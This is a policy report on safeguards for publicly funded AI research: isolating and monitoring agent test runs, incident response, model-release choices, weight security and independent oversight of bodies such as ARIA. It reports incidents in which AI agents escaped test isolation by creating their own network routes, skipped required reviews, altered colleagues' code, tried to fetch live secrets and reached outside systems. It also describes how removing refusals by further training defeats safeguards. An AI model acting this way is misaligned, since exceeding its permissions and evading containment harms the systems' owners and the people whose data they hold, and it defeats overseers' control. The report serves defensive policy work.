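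Spot checks would probably have missed these incidents. If each involved a single run, someone who read a random 1% of the records, about 1,400 runs, would have had only a 3% chance of finding at least one of the three. Software has to search all the records and pick out the suspicious ones for people to read.

### Precautions before and during a run

Narayan told Parliament that existing good practice and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the summer's incidents. This may be optimistic about the incident that exploited an unknown flaw, but the claim is encouraging for funders because they can require good practice without waiting for new research.

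The team should check before every run that the test machine is still isolated, because anyone who adjusts the network can undo the isolation without realising. A short program inside the machine can try to reach several outside addresses, and the run should start only if every attempt fails. This check takes seconds and would probably have caught the fault in Irregular's environment.

This check wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents, because they created their own route out after the test began. The team therefore needs another barrier outside the test machine, on equipment the agent can't reach, to block unexpected traffic and raise an alarm.

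An agent should also have no more access than the experiment needs. AISI's agents needed tools, which a team could copy to a local server instead of opening up the whole internet. If the work requires one website, the team can allow access to only that one. The team should give each run its own temporary accounts and delete them afterwards, which makes it harder for one agent to leave anything for the next. These limits make a test less realistic, since a human attacker would have the whole internet, and AISI wants to preserve some of that realism. The team should have to write down what the experiment would lose without each connection.

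Agents need to be monitored while they work, but they can take thousands of steps overnight, too many for a person to read. In *Cyber security*, Miller describes unrequested behaviour by agents at his own firm, HelmGuard, including changing colleagues' code and skipping required reviews. All of it was buried 50 to 100 steps into a task. One agent tried to fetch secrets from the firm's live systems, but the firm's defences stopped it. Miller has a commercial interest in the subject, but his examples are modest and plausible. Automatic monitoring should be able to pause a run by itself, because an email alert sent on a Saturday may go unread until Monday.

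The team should write the stopping rules before the experiment starts and base them on events a monitor can detect. A run should stop if the agent contacts an address that isn't on the approved list, opens an account, sends a message to a real person, or notes that its target might not be simulated. Without rules set in advance, researchers will have to decide in the middle of an interesting experiment whether what they are seeing is bad enough to end it.

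A named person, with a deputy, should be on call for the whole run and able to stop it without asking the project leader. Stopping a run by mistake costs little: at about £130 a run, the price of AISI's newer range, stopping ten harmless runs out of 122 would waste £1,300. Halting a whole programme costs far more, and someone independent of the team should make that decision.

Ending a run doesn't cancel the passwords and accounts that the agent obtained during it. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by a software company executive, argues that it helps most to know which credentials and network paths an agent could reach, and to be able to cut off each one separately. The person on call needs a list of these credentials and paths before the run begins.

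### When a contractor runs the test

Many universities will, with good reason, hire a more experienced firm to test their models, but Irregular's experience did not prevent the fault in its environment. That fault affected Anthropic, and OpenAI said that its models had also got out during testing by Irregular. Meta reported a similar case on 6 August. If a dozen British laboratories used the same firm, one misconfiguration could affect all of them.

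The laboratory should remain responsible to its funder for whatever its model does in a contractor's hands. The laboratory chose the contractor and supplied the model, and the public has no say in either. The contract should settle who checks the isolation, who watches the run, how long the contractor keeps the records, and who contacts the victim if something goes wrong. Otherwise, each side may assume that the other has contacted the victim. The contractor should also have to tell all its customers about a fault as soon as it finds one, since any customer might be running the same test.

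### The first hours of an incident

The National Cyber Security Centre's guidance on preparing for disruptive cyber attacks, published on 1 October, recommends settling the plans, people and decisions in advance (HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026)). A laboratory that runs agents needs the same preparation for an attack it starts by accident. The suggested timetable below is based on what AISI managed to do and where it was slow.

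| Time after the alert | Step | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|---|
| First 15 minutes | Stop | Cuts the network connection and pauses all similar runs |
| First hour | Preserve records | Copies the machines and logs, then cancels the agent's accounts and passwords |
| Hours 1 to 4 | Notify those affected | Traces whom the agent reached and warns anyone still at risk |
| Hours 4 to 24 | Report | Tells the funder, the National Cyber Security Centre and any platform the agent used |
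| Days 2 to 7 | Review | Searches all related runs and publishes a first account |
| When the cause is fixed | Restart | Begins with a few closely watched runs, after someone outside the team agrees |

Switching off a machine erases its working memory, which may hold the best evidence of what the agent was doing. It's usually better to disconnect the machine and freeze it, which is equally safe for outsiders. But if the agent has copied itself or its passwords elsewhere, those passwords need to be cancelled immediately, even if the evidence hasn't been fully copied.

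A victim shouldn't have to wait for a warning while researchers investigate, even though the researchers will want to understand the incident before telling anyone. AISI needed days to go through all its runs, even with automatic searches. The first warning can be three sentences long, covering which system the agent touched, when, and what to look for, and the laboratory can correct it later.

A team under pressure is most likely to skip safety checks when it restarts an experiment. A nine-month project that stops for six weeks loses about a sixth of its time. The funder could reduce this pressure by extending the grant when a team promptly reports an incident. Before restarting, the team should recreate the conditions that led to the incident in a sealed environment and confirm that the new barrier works.

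### What a late warning costs

The owner of the other system suffers most of the harm from a delay. Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, faced this kind of problem when the OpenAI agent mentioned earlier got into a government portal. The agent accessed private data but, as far as the Australian government knew, no medical records, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*.

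How reassuring this is depends on how much evidence the investigators could still see. Suppose a health portal keeps detailed logs for 30 days. If the laboratory warns officials 3 days after the incident, they can trace every page the agent opened and write to the forty patients concerned. If the warning comes after 45 days, the relevant logs are gone, and officials must either write to every patient or tell the public that they don't know who was affected. During the delay, anyone else who finds the same weakness can use it too.

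A late warning also delays legal protection. Under UK data protection law, an organisation normally has 72 hours from becoming aware of a serious breach of personal data to report it to the regulator. A hospital can't warn its patients if it doesn't know that an agent has accessed its records.

### Britain's plans for AI incidents

On 12 October the government announced that the National Cyber Security Centre and AISI were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a major incident could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments normally prepare for, and would need new expertise.

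In his September statement, Narayan said the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build a government capability for responding to incidents with AI agents. He didn't say how the government would divide the money between them.

On 19 October, a week after the announcement, the government advanced the legal part by tabling an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The House of Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

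The new clause lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. Miller objects that a firm can't lose oversight it never had. He also reports that when the MP Chi Onwurah asked for one example of a case the clause would cover, the minister said he might need to reply by letter. Reporting near misses would remain voluntary, so nobody would have had to report the agent that tried to get HelmGuard's secrets, because it caused no incident.

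The bill's duties fall mainly on essential services and the firms that supply them with computing. The Cabinet Office said it would work out the details with "the operators who would need to deliver them", which supports the Ada Lovelace Institute's worry that the victims would do the reporting. If a university's agent attacked a hospital, the hospital might have to report the attack within 24 hours while the university had no such duty. If the agent harassed a volunteer who maintains free software, as AISI's agent did, the bill would probably not require anyone to report it.

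By 30 November the government was promising a National Cyber Action Plan for the following week (ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, wants to go much further by requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to the government and giving ministers emergency powers to direct companies and restrict access to models during a crisis (Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*). These measures wouldn't necessarily cover universities.

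### Reporting accidents the way biologists do

Biologists already have a duty of this kind. Under the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014, a laboratory must immediately report an accident with modified organisms to the authorities, in practice the Health and Safety Executive. It has to describe the circumstances, say what escaped and how much, provide the information needed to assess the danger to people and the environment, and explain its response. If a foreseeable accident could seriously affect people outside the building, the laboratory needs an emergency plan before the work starts.

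The duty to report an accident applies to whoever does the work, whether a company or a university, even if no one is selling a product. The report also comes from the laboratory where the accident began, whose staff know far more about it than the victims do. AI research could adopt the same arrangement.

However, the definition of an accident would need to change. The 2014 regulations define it as a significant, unintended release that presents a hazard. Copied word for word, that definition would cover the Hugging Face breach, where agents escaped, but could miss AISI's case, where nothing escaped because the agents already had internet access. An AI rule should therefore cover any unauthorised action that affects people or computers outside the experiment, or would have done so if a barrier hadn't stopped it, whether or not it involves an escape.

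Grant terms could create this reporting duty sooner than Parliament can. UKRI's standard terms don't clearly require grantees to report an agent that breaks into someone's computer. AISI's template for the Alignment Project comes closer because it requires them to report threats to the project's reputation, and individual awards may go further than either. UKRI could close the gap by requiring every grantee to report, within 24 hours, any unauthorised action an agent takes outside the project.

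Near misses need a lighter reporting procedure, or the reports will overwhelm whoever reads them. The laboratory imagined earlier, whose agent attempts 150 unauthorised attacks a year, would have 150 near misses to describe if it blocked them all. It could instead send UKRI a monthly total and write up only new kinds of near miss. UKRI could then circulate anonymised versions of these write-ups to its other grantees, with help from AISI.

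TechRadar reported that more than 2,000 malicious packages were uploaded to a public library of shared code in May 2026, and that researchers attributed them to a swarm of OpenAI's agents. If the researchers are right, a prompt and widely shared report would have given other laboratories about two months to check their test environments before the attack on Hugging Face.

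## Deciding what to publish and who gets the model

Publishing research can cause harm even if the laboratory contained every experiment, but publication is much of what the public pays for. If a grant produces a model that spots cancer in scans, other hospitals should be able to check it and use it. Releasing an agent that finds flaws in hospital software would leave the public worse off if criminals got a copy.

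### Two sets of rules

UKRI's *UK Research and Innovation open access policy* requires journal articles to be free to read from the day of publication, normally under a licence that lets anyone reuse the text with credit. Each article must explain how readers can get the underlying materials, which can include code and software. The materials should be "as open as possible and as closed as necessary". The policy gives commercial confidentiality and information about identifiable people as examples of good reasons to restrict data, and UKRI's *Making your research data open* adds security as another.

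UKRI's open access policy doesn't require anyone to submit an article to a journal. It also doesn't cover preprints, the early versions that scientists post online themselves, though UKRI encourages them. A paper may therefore already be public as a preprint before a journal editor considers whether it is dangerous.

Under its trusted research principles, UKRI expects universities to give data only to people who clearly need it, and only for as long as they need it. Export controls can cover algorithms as well as equipment, and the exemption for basic research doesn't apply if there are concerns about the recipient, the destination or the intended use. Posting a model online makes it permanently available to anyone, anywhere. Yet the same principles require published findings to comply with the open access and open data policies, so a team that reads both sets of rules may still not know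 what to do.

The two new university laboratories will face this problem soon. According to UKRI, the London laboratory's job is to develop open-source models, and Oxford's will turn its discoveries into open-source tools. Their funding call includes a request for openness but no test for when openness would be unwise. It will be very hard for a laboratory to withhold a model when its purpose is to release one.

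Biology has a clearer rule, with no equivalent for teams whose agents break into computers. UKRI's *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, updated in June 2026, covers all the biological and biomedical research UKRI funds. That includes work funded by EPSRC, so the policy reaches further than the 2005 joint position. The policy's examples of risky research include using AI to design pathogens, and "unrestricted access" to computational tools that could enable misuse. Researchers must consider national and biological security before they share anything, and must tell UKRI if the risk of misuse grows during the project. UKRI promises that declaring a risk won't count against an application.

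UKRI could fix this through its new research data policy, published in October 2026 for funding opportunities that open from 1 April 2027. The policy also sets expectations for sharing software and other "research-relevant digital objects" (UKRI (2026)), which seem to include model weights. UKRI is still preparing its template for data management plans, and could use it to ask each team what weights it will produce, who will get them, and what test result would change the plan.

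### Five ways to release a model

The choice is wider than publishing everything or nothing. The options below run from the most open to the least.

| Option | What the laboratory can undo | What science loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full release of weights, code and training data | Nothing, once other people have copies | Nothing |
| Open weights without the data | Nothing, once other people have copies | Outsiders can't check what the model learned from or train it again |
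| Access through an online service | Nearly everything: it can block users, add filters or shut the service | Outsiders can't look inside the model, or repeat old results after it changes |
| Access for vetted researchers | Future access, but not copies already downloaded | Applications take time, and people without a recognised employer may not qualify |
| No release | Everything, unless someone steals the weights | Nobody else can check the model or build on it |

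A laboratory that is unsure about a model should start one step further down the table than it would like, because it can become more open later but not less. It should also set a date for reconsidering. Without one, a temporary restriction can easily remain in place until after the doctoral students who needed the model have left.

Vetted access is much safer if researchers log in to a machine that the laboratory controls. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Researchers who log in can still examine the model's internal workings and train it further without taking a copy. The laboratory has to supply the computer time, which would be a good use of the AI Research Resource.

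The paper and the model can also have different levels of access. A team could publish its method in full, share the weights only with vetted researchers, and explain in the paper's data statement how to apply for them.

### What happens once the weights are out

Attempts to stop people from training away an open model's refusals have not worked so far. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing techniques consistently fail within several hundred steps of further training. A step is one small update to the model, so this takes little work for anyone who can rent a processor.

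How much harm this does depends partly on what else people can download. O'Brien and colleagues, who work at AISI and the non-profit research group EleutherAI, estimate that open models are six to twelve months behind closed ones in capability. In late 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated the average gap at about three months, using an index that combines many tests. Claude Mythos Preview first completed AISI's 32-step attack in April 2026. If the gap stays between three months and a year, an open model that can do the same should appear between July 2026 and April 2027.

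A university that withholds a model therefore probably delays attackers by months rather than stopping them permanently. That delay can be valuable if hospitals use it to repair their software. Releasing a university model that is weaker than the best open ones gives attackers very little they don't already have. But these estimates are averages over general-purpose models, and a small, specialised model can be far behind overall and still be the best in the world at one dangerous task.

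Releasing models openly also lets safety researchers do work that is hard to do with a company's model. O'Brien and colleagues released a set of models that differ in whether their training included text about dangerous biology, so anyone can study how that text affects a model. Outsiders who can only send questions to a company's chatbot can't run this experiment. Open models also make replication easier, because a downloaded model stays the same, whereas a company can change or retire an online one while a paper that depends on it is still under review.

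Countries without large AI companies also benefit from open models. They can adapt a model to their own languages and run it on their own computers, and no foreign government can cut off their access. British ministers should see why that matters after this autumn's dispute over AISI's access to American models.

### Switzerland's open model

Switzerland has gone further than Britain in publishing a publicly funded model. Its two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, training code, intermediate versions, tests and scripts for rebuilding the training data (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*).

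Training the larger Apertus model took about 6 million GPU-hours, three times the yearly allocation of one of Britain's new laboratories. It used 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about two thirds of the level at which EU law presumes a systemic risk. The training text covers more than 1,800 languages. The model can translate Romansh, which has about 60,000 speakers and little commercial value to companies. In the developers' tests, it translated Romansh better than Meta's Llama 3.3, a model of the same size.

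Anyone could remove protections added after the main training, so the developers worked on the data first. They removed personal information, toxic text, and material from websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect it, even if it had been collected before the request. They also changed the training method to make the model less likely to memorise long passages. In tests on books that had appeared up to 128 times in its training data, the model could recite almost none of them, apart from famous texts such as the Bible and Shakespeare, which had also appeared in many other versions. Preventing memorisation matters for an open model because nobody can later remove a private letter from copies that other people hold.

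The developers chose not to try to make the model resist determined misuse, and left that to whoever builds a product with it. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the 70-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers about 10% of the time when testers simply asked and 36% when they used known tricks. The developers also tested by hand for help with weapons, medical disinformation and propaganda in less common languages. They found room for improvement but nothing that justified delaying the release, and set up a public page for reporting problems.

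The Apertus release was careful, but the data filters mainly dealt with privacy, copyright and offensive language, none of which covers instructions for making a weapon. The better argument for releasing Apertus is that it was not very capable. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the larger version scored 31%, where guessing would score 25%. Llama 3.3 scored 60% and anyone could already download it, so someone who wanted help making a poison had no reason to choose Apertus. A public model that was more capable than every other open model would need a stronger case for release, including tests by people outside the project.

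### Biological models and their data

Biological models need separate treatment. Some work directly with DNA or proteins instead of language, so there is no conversation in which the model could refuse a request.

One proposal is to keep hazardous data out of training, since an attacker can't uncover knowledge that a model never had. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with language models of 6.9 billion parameters. A program searched the training text for terms linked to dangerous biology and flagged any document that contained at least two. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. A milder version used a small AI classifier in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

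The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and no worse on unrelated subjects. The researchers then simulated an attack by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The protection withstood this training and lasted more than ten times as long as earlier kinds.

That is a very good result, but the attack was a small one. By the rule of thumb used earlier, it took

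6 × 6.9 × 10^9 × 3 × 10^8 ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP,

or about 9 GPU-hours. An attacker could easily afford a hundred times as much computation, though finding enough relevant text would be harder. The researchers also measured knowledge with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones, and their models were far smaller than the best open ones. And a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. None of the defences they tested survived an attacker who combined further training with supplied documents.

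Withholding data seems to work less well for models of DNA. The developers of Evo 2, an open model that analyses and generates genetic sequences, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that further training on such viruses quickly restored the missing abilities in some cases. This isn't very surprising, because the genomes of many viruses can be downloaded from public databases, whereas knowledge about making weapons is scattered across thousands of documents.

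Filtering therefore protects best when the data is hard to get, so some biosecurity researchers propose sorting biological data into tiers, much as laboratories sort pathogens. Nearly all of it would stay open. Only registered researchers could use data that links changes in a virus to how well it spreads or evades immunity, and they could use the most dangerous part only on secure computers that nobody can copy from. The rules would apply mainly to new data, since nobody can recall what is already public.

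Officials could prevent a lot of useful research if they drew the tiers too broadly. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained on a public archive that biologists had been filling for decades, and few of them could have foreseen that use. A reasonable compromise is to train two versions of a model. Everyone could download the filtered version, while scientists at the AI Biosecurity Lab could log in to the unfiltered one, because they need a model trained on virus data to detect viruses.

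### The bird flu papers

A public dispute among biologists over publishing dangerous results shows the risk of leaving the decision until the end of a project. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. The teams wanted to find out whether the virus could become a pandemic threat and which mutations to watch for, and the US National Institutes of Health helped pay for both projects.

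Fouchier described his results at a conference in September 2011, by which time both teams had sent papers to leading journals. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The journals were prepared to consider this if the government found a way to give the full methods to scientists who needed them. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

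In February the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, mostly flu experts, including both team leaders. They favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay, partly because nobody could quickly build a system for sharing the missing details with the right people. In March the American board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its mind, backing Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending his paper to the journal. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

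People still disagree about whether full publication was right. Health officials could use the findings to look for worrying mutations in wild birds, but someone could also use them to make the virus. By the time the board had to decide, it could do little more than recommend cutting a few pages from a paper. The viruses were already in freezers and could escape or be stolen. Reviewers and colleagues had seen the manuscripts, and everyone in the field knew that the experiment could succeed, which is often the most useful thing for a rival to know.

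The US government responded in March 2012 by telling its agencies to look for this kind of risk in the research they fund, which eventually led to the screening rules described earlier. A funder of AI research also needs to settle the terms of release early, because by the end of a project students have theses to finish, partners expect the model, and several people may have copies of the weights on their laptops.

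### Guarding weights that stay private

Withholding a model achieves little if someone can steal the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, sets out five levels of security, each defined by the kind of attacker it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
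| 2 | A skilled individual looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or a dishonest insider | $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, making the theft a top priority | $1 billion |

A well-run university could reach level 2 with measures it should have anyway, such as prompt software updates, two-step logins and regular checks on who has access. Many university networks probably fall short of this, because thousands of students and visitors use them and departments often buy their own equipment.

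Level 3 is possible for a few projects but would change how researchers work. They would keep one or two copies of the weights on dedicated machines, allow only a handful of named people to access them, and ban copies on laptops. Some universities already handle medical records in a similar way. Insiders are harder to guard against, because a research group usually depends on trust, and a student who wants to work at home over Christmas may not see copying the weights as theft.

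A programme can limit how fast data leaves the machine that stores the model. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A thief could copy it in about 19 minutes over an ordinary fast connection of one gigabit per second, but would need 13 days at one megabit per second. AISI took about three days to notice its agents' activity in July, which would be far too late to stop the first copy but soon enough to stop the second. Researchers rarely need to send out more than text and test scores, so the limit would seldom slow their work.

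Universities cannot meet levels 4 and 5, which require specialised hardware, constant monitoring and vetted staff. RAND thought that even the largest AI companies would need help from national security agencies to reach level 5. If a university trains a model that a foreign state would spend $10 million to steal, another organisation should store the model.

### One model, three test results

Suppose a university has trained a model with 30 billion parameters on scientific papers and promised its funder to publish the weights. Before release, outside testers remove the model's refusals, train it further on biology, and ask it 200 unpublished questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. They do the same with the best open model available, which answers 55% correctly.

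The testers want to know how much better or worse the new model is. If it scores p and the open model scores q on n questions each, the 95% interval for the difference is approximately

p − q ± 1.96 × √[(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n].

| New model's score | Difference from the best open model, in percentage points | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25 to 5 worse | Publish the weights |
| 63% | Between 2 worse and 18 better | Wait, and let vetted researchers log in |
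| 81% | 17 to 35 better | Don't release |

With a score of 40%, the model gives an attacker nothing beyond what a better open model already offers. If tests of cyber attacks and other plausible harms give similar results, the university should publish the weights, the code and as much of the data as the law allows. It should first check whether the release would end its exemption from EU law. It should also publish the scores but keep the test questions private so that the next team can use them.

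If the new model scores 63% on 200 questions, it may be no better than the open one or a good deal better, and the test can't settle which. A team that wants to publish will be tempted to say that the tests found no significant difference. That is true, but it isn't enough to justify a release that can't be undone, because the model may still be a good deal better. With 800 questions and the same scores, the interval would narrow to between 3 and 13 points better. Biosecurity specialists could then judge whether the extra questions the model gets right cover the steps where attackers usually fail.

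While the model is withheld, vetted researchers can use it on the university's machines, and the team can consider training a filtered version for everyone else. The university should review its decision after six months. By then other developers may have released an equally capable model, in which case withholding this one would no longer protect anyone.

At 81%, the university should keep the weights private and tell UKRI and AISI at once. Even a public online service would be unwise, since people would probably get round its filters. The researchers may still be able to publish a paper, but someone should check that it doesn't explain how to build the same model. The funder should have agreed at the start to count a justified decision not to release the model as completing the project, so that the team doesn't lose its next grant for acting responsibly.

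The university also has to decide where to keep the model. Level 3 security might be enough for a few weeks while specialists confirm the result. After that, the university should transfer the weights to a government facility that can protect them, has a use for them and will take them. If there isn't one, it should delete every copy.

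## Giving someone outside the project the power to stop it

Someone outside a publicly funded AI project needs to be able to stop it. Most of the safeguards described so far depend on decisions like a university's choice to delete a dangerous model it spent years building. The people who make these decisions usually built the system, funded it or told a minister that it would succeed. Many of them will decide well, but a public programme shouldn't have to rely on that.

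Many people already oversee publicly funded research by reading reports about it. To be effective, an overseer must also see the facts in time to act, understand them, be able to halt the work, and not depend on the project's success for money, promotion or reputation.

Suppose an agent in a university laboratory starts copying its passwords to outside servers. A committee that meets every six months will hear about it three months later on average. A lawyer who gets the logs the same afternoon may not realise that they matter. The professor in charge will understand them at once, but may be reluctant to stop the project with a paper due on Friday. An outside expert with the logs and no stake in the paper may only be able to object in writing.

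### An agency that Parliament wanted left alone

The research agency ARIA is the hardest British case for this kind of outside control. The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* allows it to give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but has a high risk of failure. Ministers can't dissolve the agency until February 2032.

ETC Group's *ARIA*, a hostile report from the environmental campaign group in March 2026, argues that the agency blurs the financial risk that research won't work with risks to health and the environment. ARIA's written policy does separate them. According to its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026), the agency accepts a high risk that programmes will fail but only a low risk to safety, security and the environment.

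That is the right distinction, but little of what ARIA monitors reflects it. The six top risks in its annual report include passive management, a cyber attack on ARIA and the loss of key staff, but not the risk that a funded project might hurt someone. ARIA's internal auditors produced four reports during the year, on the diversity of job applicants, data governance, programme monitoring and partnerships. An obvious addition would be a report on how ARIA handles dangerous research.

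Inside ARIA, a programme director proposes what to fund and the chief executive approves it. The director must consider ethical questions before asking for approval, and publishes the idea early so that outsiders can comment. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, told MPs in September 2025 that the board stays out of individual programmes and projects (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, 2025). The board's ethics committee reviews programmes and makes recommendations. It met only once in ARIA's first two years, according to ETC Group, and twice in 2025–26, although ARIA's risk framework provides for three reviews a year. ARIA's ethics advisers help programme directors and took part in choosing some projects.

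ARIA's sponsoring department sees less of its work than one might expect. The MP Kit Malthouse pointed out that when the Metropolitan Police draw money from the Home Office, officials ask questions. ARIA, by contrast, got approval for a single business case at the start and now draws cash as it needs it. Ilan Gur, then its chief executive, called this a "finance-to-finance conversation". He met a senior official every month or two, and the same official observed three of the four board meetings in 2025–26. By the end of that year ARIA was funding more than 200 teams, too many for anyone to keep track of through occasional meetings.

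Ministers can give ARIA any direction that they consider "necessary or expedient in the interests of national security", and ARIA must obey. This would presumably cover halting work on a model that could help someone attack the power grid. Ministers can also demand information, which ARIA must provide unless data protection law or legal privilege prevents it, but a minister has to suspect a problem before asking about it. DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement Feb 2023* (2023), which governs routine dealings between the two sides, creates no legal powers.

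Ministers may also be too fond of a project to stop it. According to ETC Group, when officials advised Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, to keep his distance from ARIA's research into cooling the climate, he replied that he wanted to "nail this to my mast". A minister who has said that in public will find it harder to halt the work later.

### Asking ARIA for documents

Newspapers and campaigners can sometimes find what officials miss. ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act because nobody added it to the list of bodies the Act covers, according to Prospect's *The weekly constitutional*. DARPA, the American defence agency on which ministers modelled ARIA, must answer freedom of information requests.

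Clifford argues that ARIA is small and already publishes a great deal. He told MPs that an ARIA covered by the Act but less open than today would be worse. Handling requests could be a real burden for an agency with 86 staff. In a House of Lords exchange about ARIA in July 2025, Lord Watts warned that someone could use AI to produce 100,000 requests in half an hour (Hansard, 2025). ARIA does publish a lot, including proposals and contracts for the climate programme.

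Outsiders can also request information that an agency has chosen not to publish. ARIA's record on such requests is mixed. Separate regulations on environmental information do apply to it, and when journalists used them to ask about the Scoping Our Planet programme, ARIA argued that the information wasn't environmental and lost. In a later case about the climate-cooling programme, ARIA handed over project proposals when the requester asked it to reconsider, and the regulator accepted that ARIA held nothing else, according to the ICO's *Advanced Research & Invention Agency* (2026).

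Oddly, this means anyone can demand papers about an experiment on clouds, but not about an AI system that designs and runs biology experiments. The government could close this gap by adding ARIA to the list. The Act's existing exemptions for security and commercial secrets would still apply, as would its limit on the cost of answering a request. Lord Vallance, as science minister, said the government had no plans to add ARIA.

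Conflicts of interest are another reason for outside scrutiny. ARIA's programme directors can't fund anything in which they have a financial interest. But when Malthouse asked what would stop a director from leaving to join an organisation they had just given £10 million, Gur said the policy was still in development. The annual report says Clifford's term as chair runs until August 2030, and he now works for Anthropic. Anyone holding both posts would have to stand aside whenever the board discussed AI research that might affect the company. ARIA publishes its board members' interests, which at least lets other people check for conflicts.

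### A committee that can speak but not stop

ARIA supervises its climate-cooling programme much more closely than its other work. The £56.8 million programme includes five outdoor experiments. ARIA set up a committee of seven outside experts, who reviewed every proposal ARIA was inclined to fund and sent their recommendations to Gur. The experts can ask for any information about the projects and can voice concerns in public at any time without asking ARIA first.

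Allison Gardner, an MP on the committee questioning Gur, asked whether these experts have the power to stop a project. "They don't," he said, and called this very important. He argued that a committee that makes the final decision becomes conservative and settles on whatever all its members can accept. ARIA exists to fund ideas that such a committee would turn down. Gardner replied that many people in AI ethics want a definite point at which someone decides whether a project goes ahead.

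The climate committee has most of what an overseer needs. Its members have the facts and the expertise, and although ARIA chose them, they don't run the programme. Their only power is to criticise it publicly. That is probably quite effective here, because journalists already follow this research and would report a critical statement the same day. Publicity would work less well for AI, because few people would understand a warning about an agent's network permissions, and a warning precise enough to be convincing might also help an attacker.

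ARIA's AI programmes do not appear to have an equivalent. ETC Group found only one similar committee, planned for a programme that would use biotechnology to help wild species adapt. The annual report mentions none for the AI Scientist projects or for Scaling Trust, a programme intended to let AI agents negotiate with one another on people's behalf. ARIA seems to have provided the most oversight where it expected the most public anger, which is not a reliable measure of how dangerous the research is.

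ARIA already stops projects. Its programme directors review each one every quarter, and the first director to launch a programme moved to close two within six months because they weren't what he had expected. Few people would call this an attack on science. The 2022 Act also allows ARIA to delegate any of its functions to a committee made up entirely of outsiders. At its next board meeting, ARIA could therefore give independent experts a binding veto over its riskiest AI projects, without waiting for Parliament.

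### How Britain licenses embryo research

Research on human embryos in the UK has been subject to a binding veto since 1991. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), a regulator that Parliament created in 1990, licenses each research project separately. Anyone who uses an embryo without a licence can go to prison for up to two years.

To apply for a licence, a laboratory submits a research plan, patient consent forms, and the name of one person who will be legally responsible for the work. It also needs approval from a research ethics committee. Outside scientists review the plan, and the HFEA's inspectors visit the laboratory and write a report. A licensing committee then decides whether to grant the licence, which covers one project at one site for up to three years.

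By law, the committee must refuse a licence unless the research is necessary or desirable for a listed purpose, such as understanding serious disease, infertility or miscarriage. The research must also need human embryos, so a team that could learn the same thing from mice won't get a licence. Nobody can get permission to keep an embryo for more than 14 days. The committee can also turn down an applicant if the premises or the responsible person are unsuitable. A rejected applicant can ask for a fresh decision by different people.

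Inspectors come back while the work is going on. If the HFEA reasonably suspects that it has grounds to revoke a licence, it can suspend the licence immediately, for up to three months at a time, while it investigates. This is a sensible precaution, because a pause does a laboratory far less harm than a ban and the regulator doesn't have to prove its case first.

The HFEA is also designed to be independent. Fewer than half of its ordinary members may be doctors or people involved in embryo research or fertility treatment, and the chair can't be one of them. Most of its money comes from fees on fertility clinics, so its income doesn't depend on whether any research project succeeds.

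In September 2015 Kathy Niakan of the Francis Crick Institute in London asked permission to edit the genes of human embryos, which no national regulator was known to have approved before. The UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) agreed about four months later, on condition that an ethics committee also approved the work before any editing began. Her team published its results in *Nature* in 2017. Her case is good evidence that bold research is possible under a strict licence, though it doesn't show how many scientists never applied.

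The HFEA has had roughly twenty research projects under licence at a time in recent years, few enough for its staff to know each one. Licensing for dangerous AI research could be just as selective. If one in fifty of ARIA's 200 teams needed a licence, that would be four teams.

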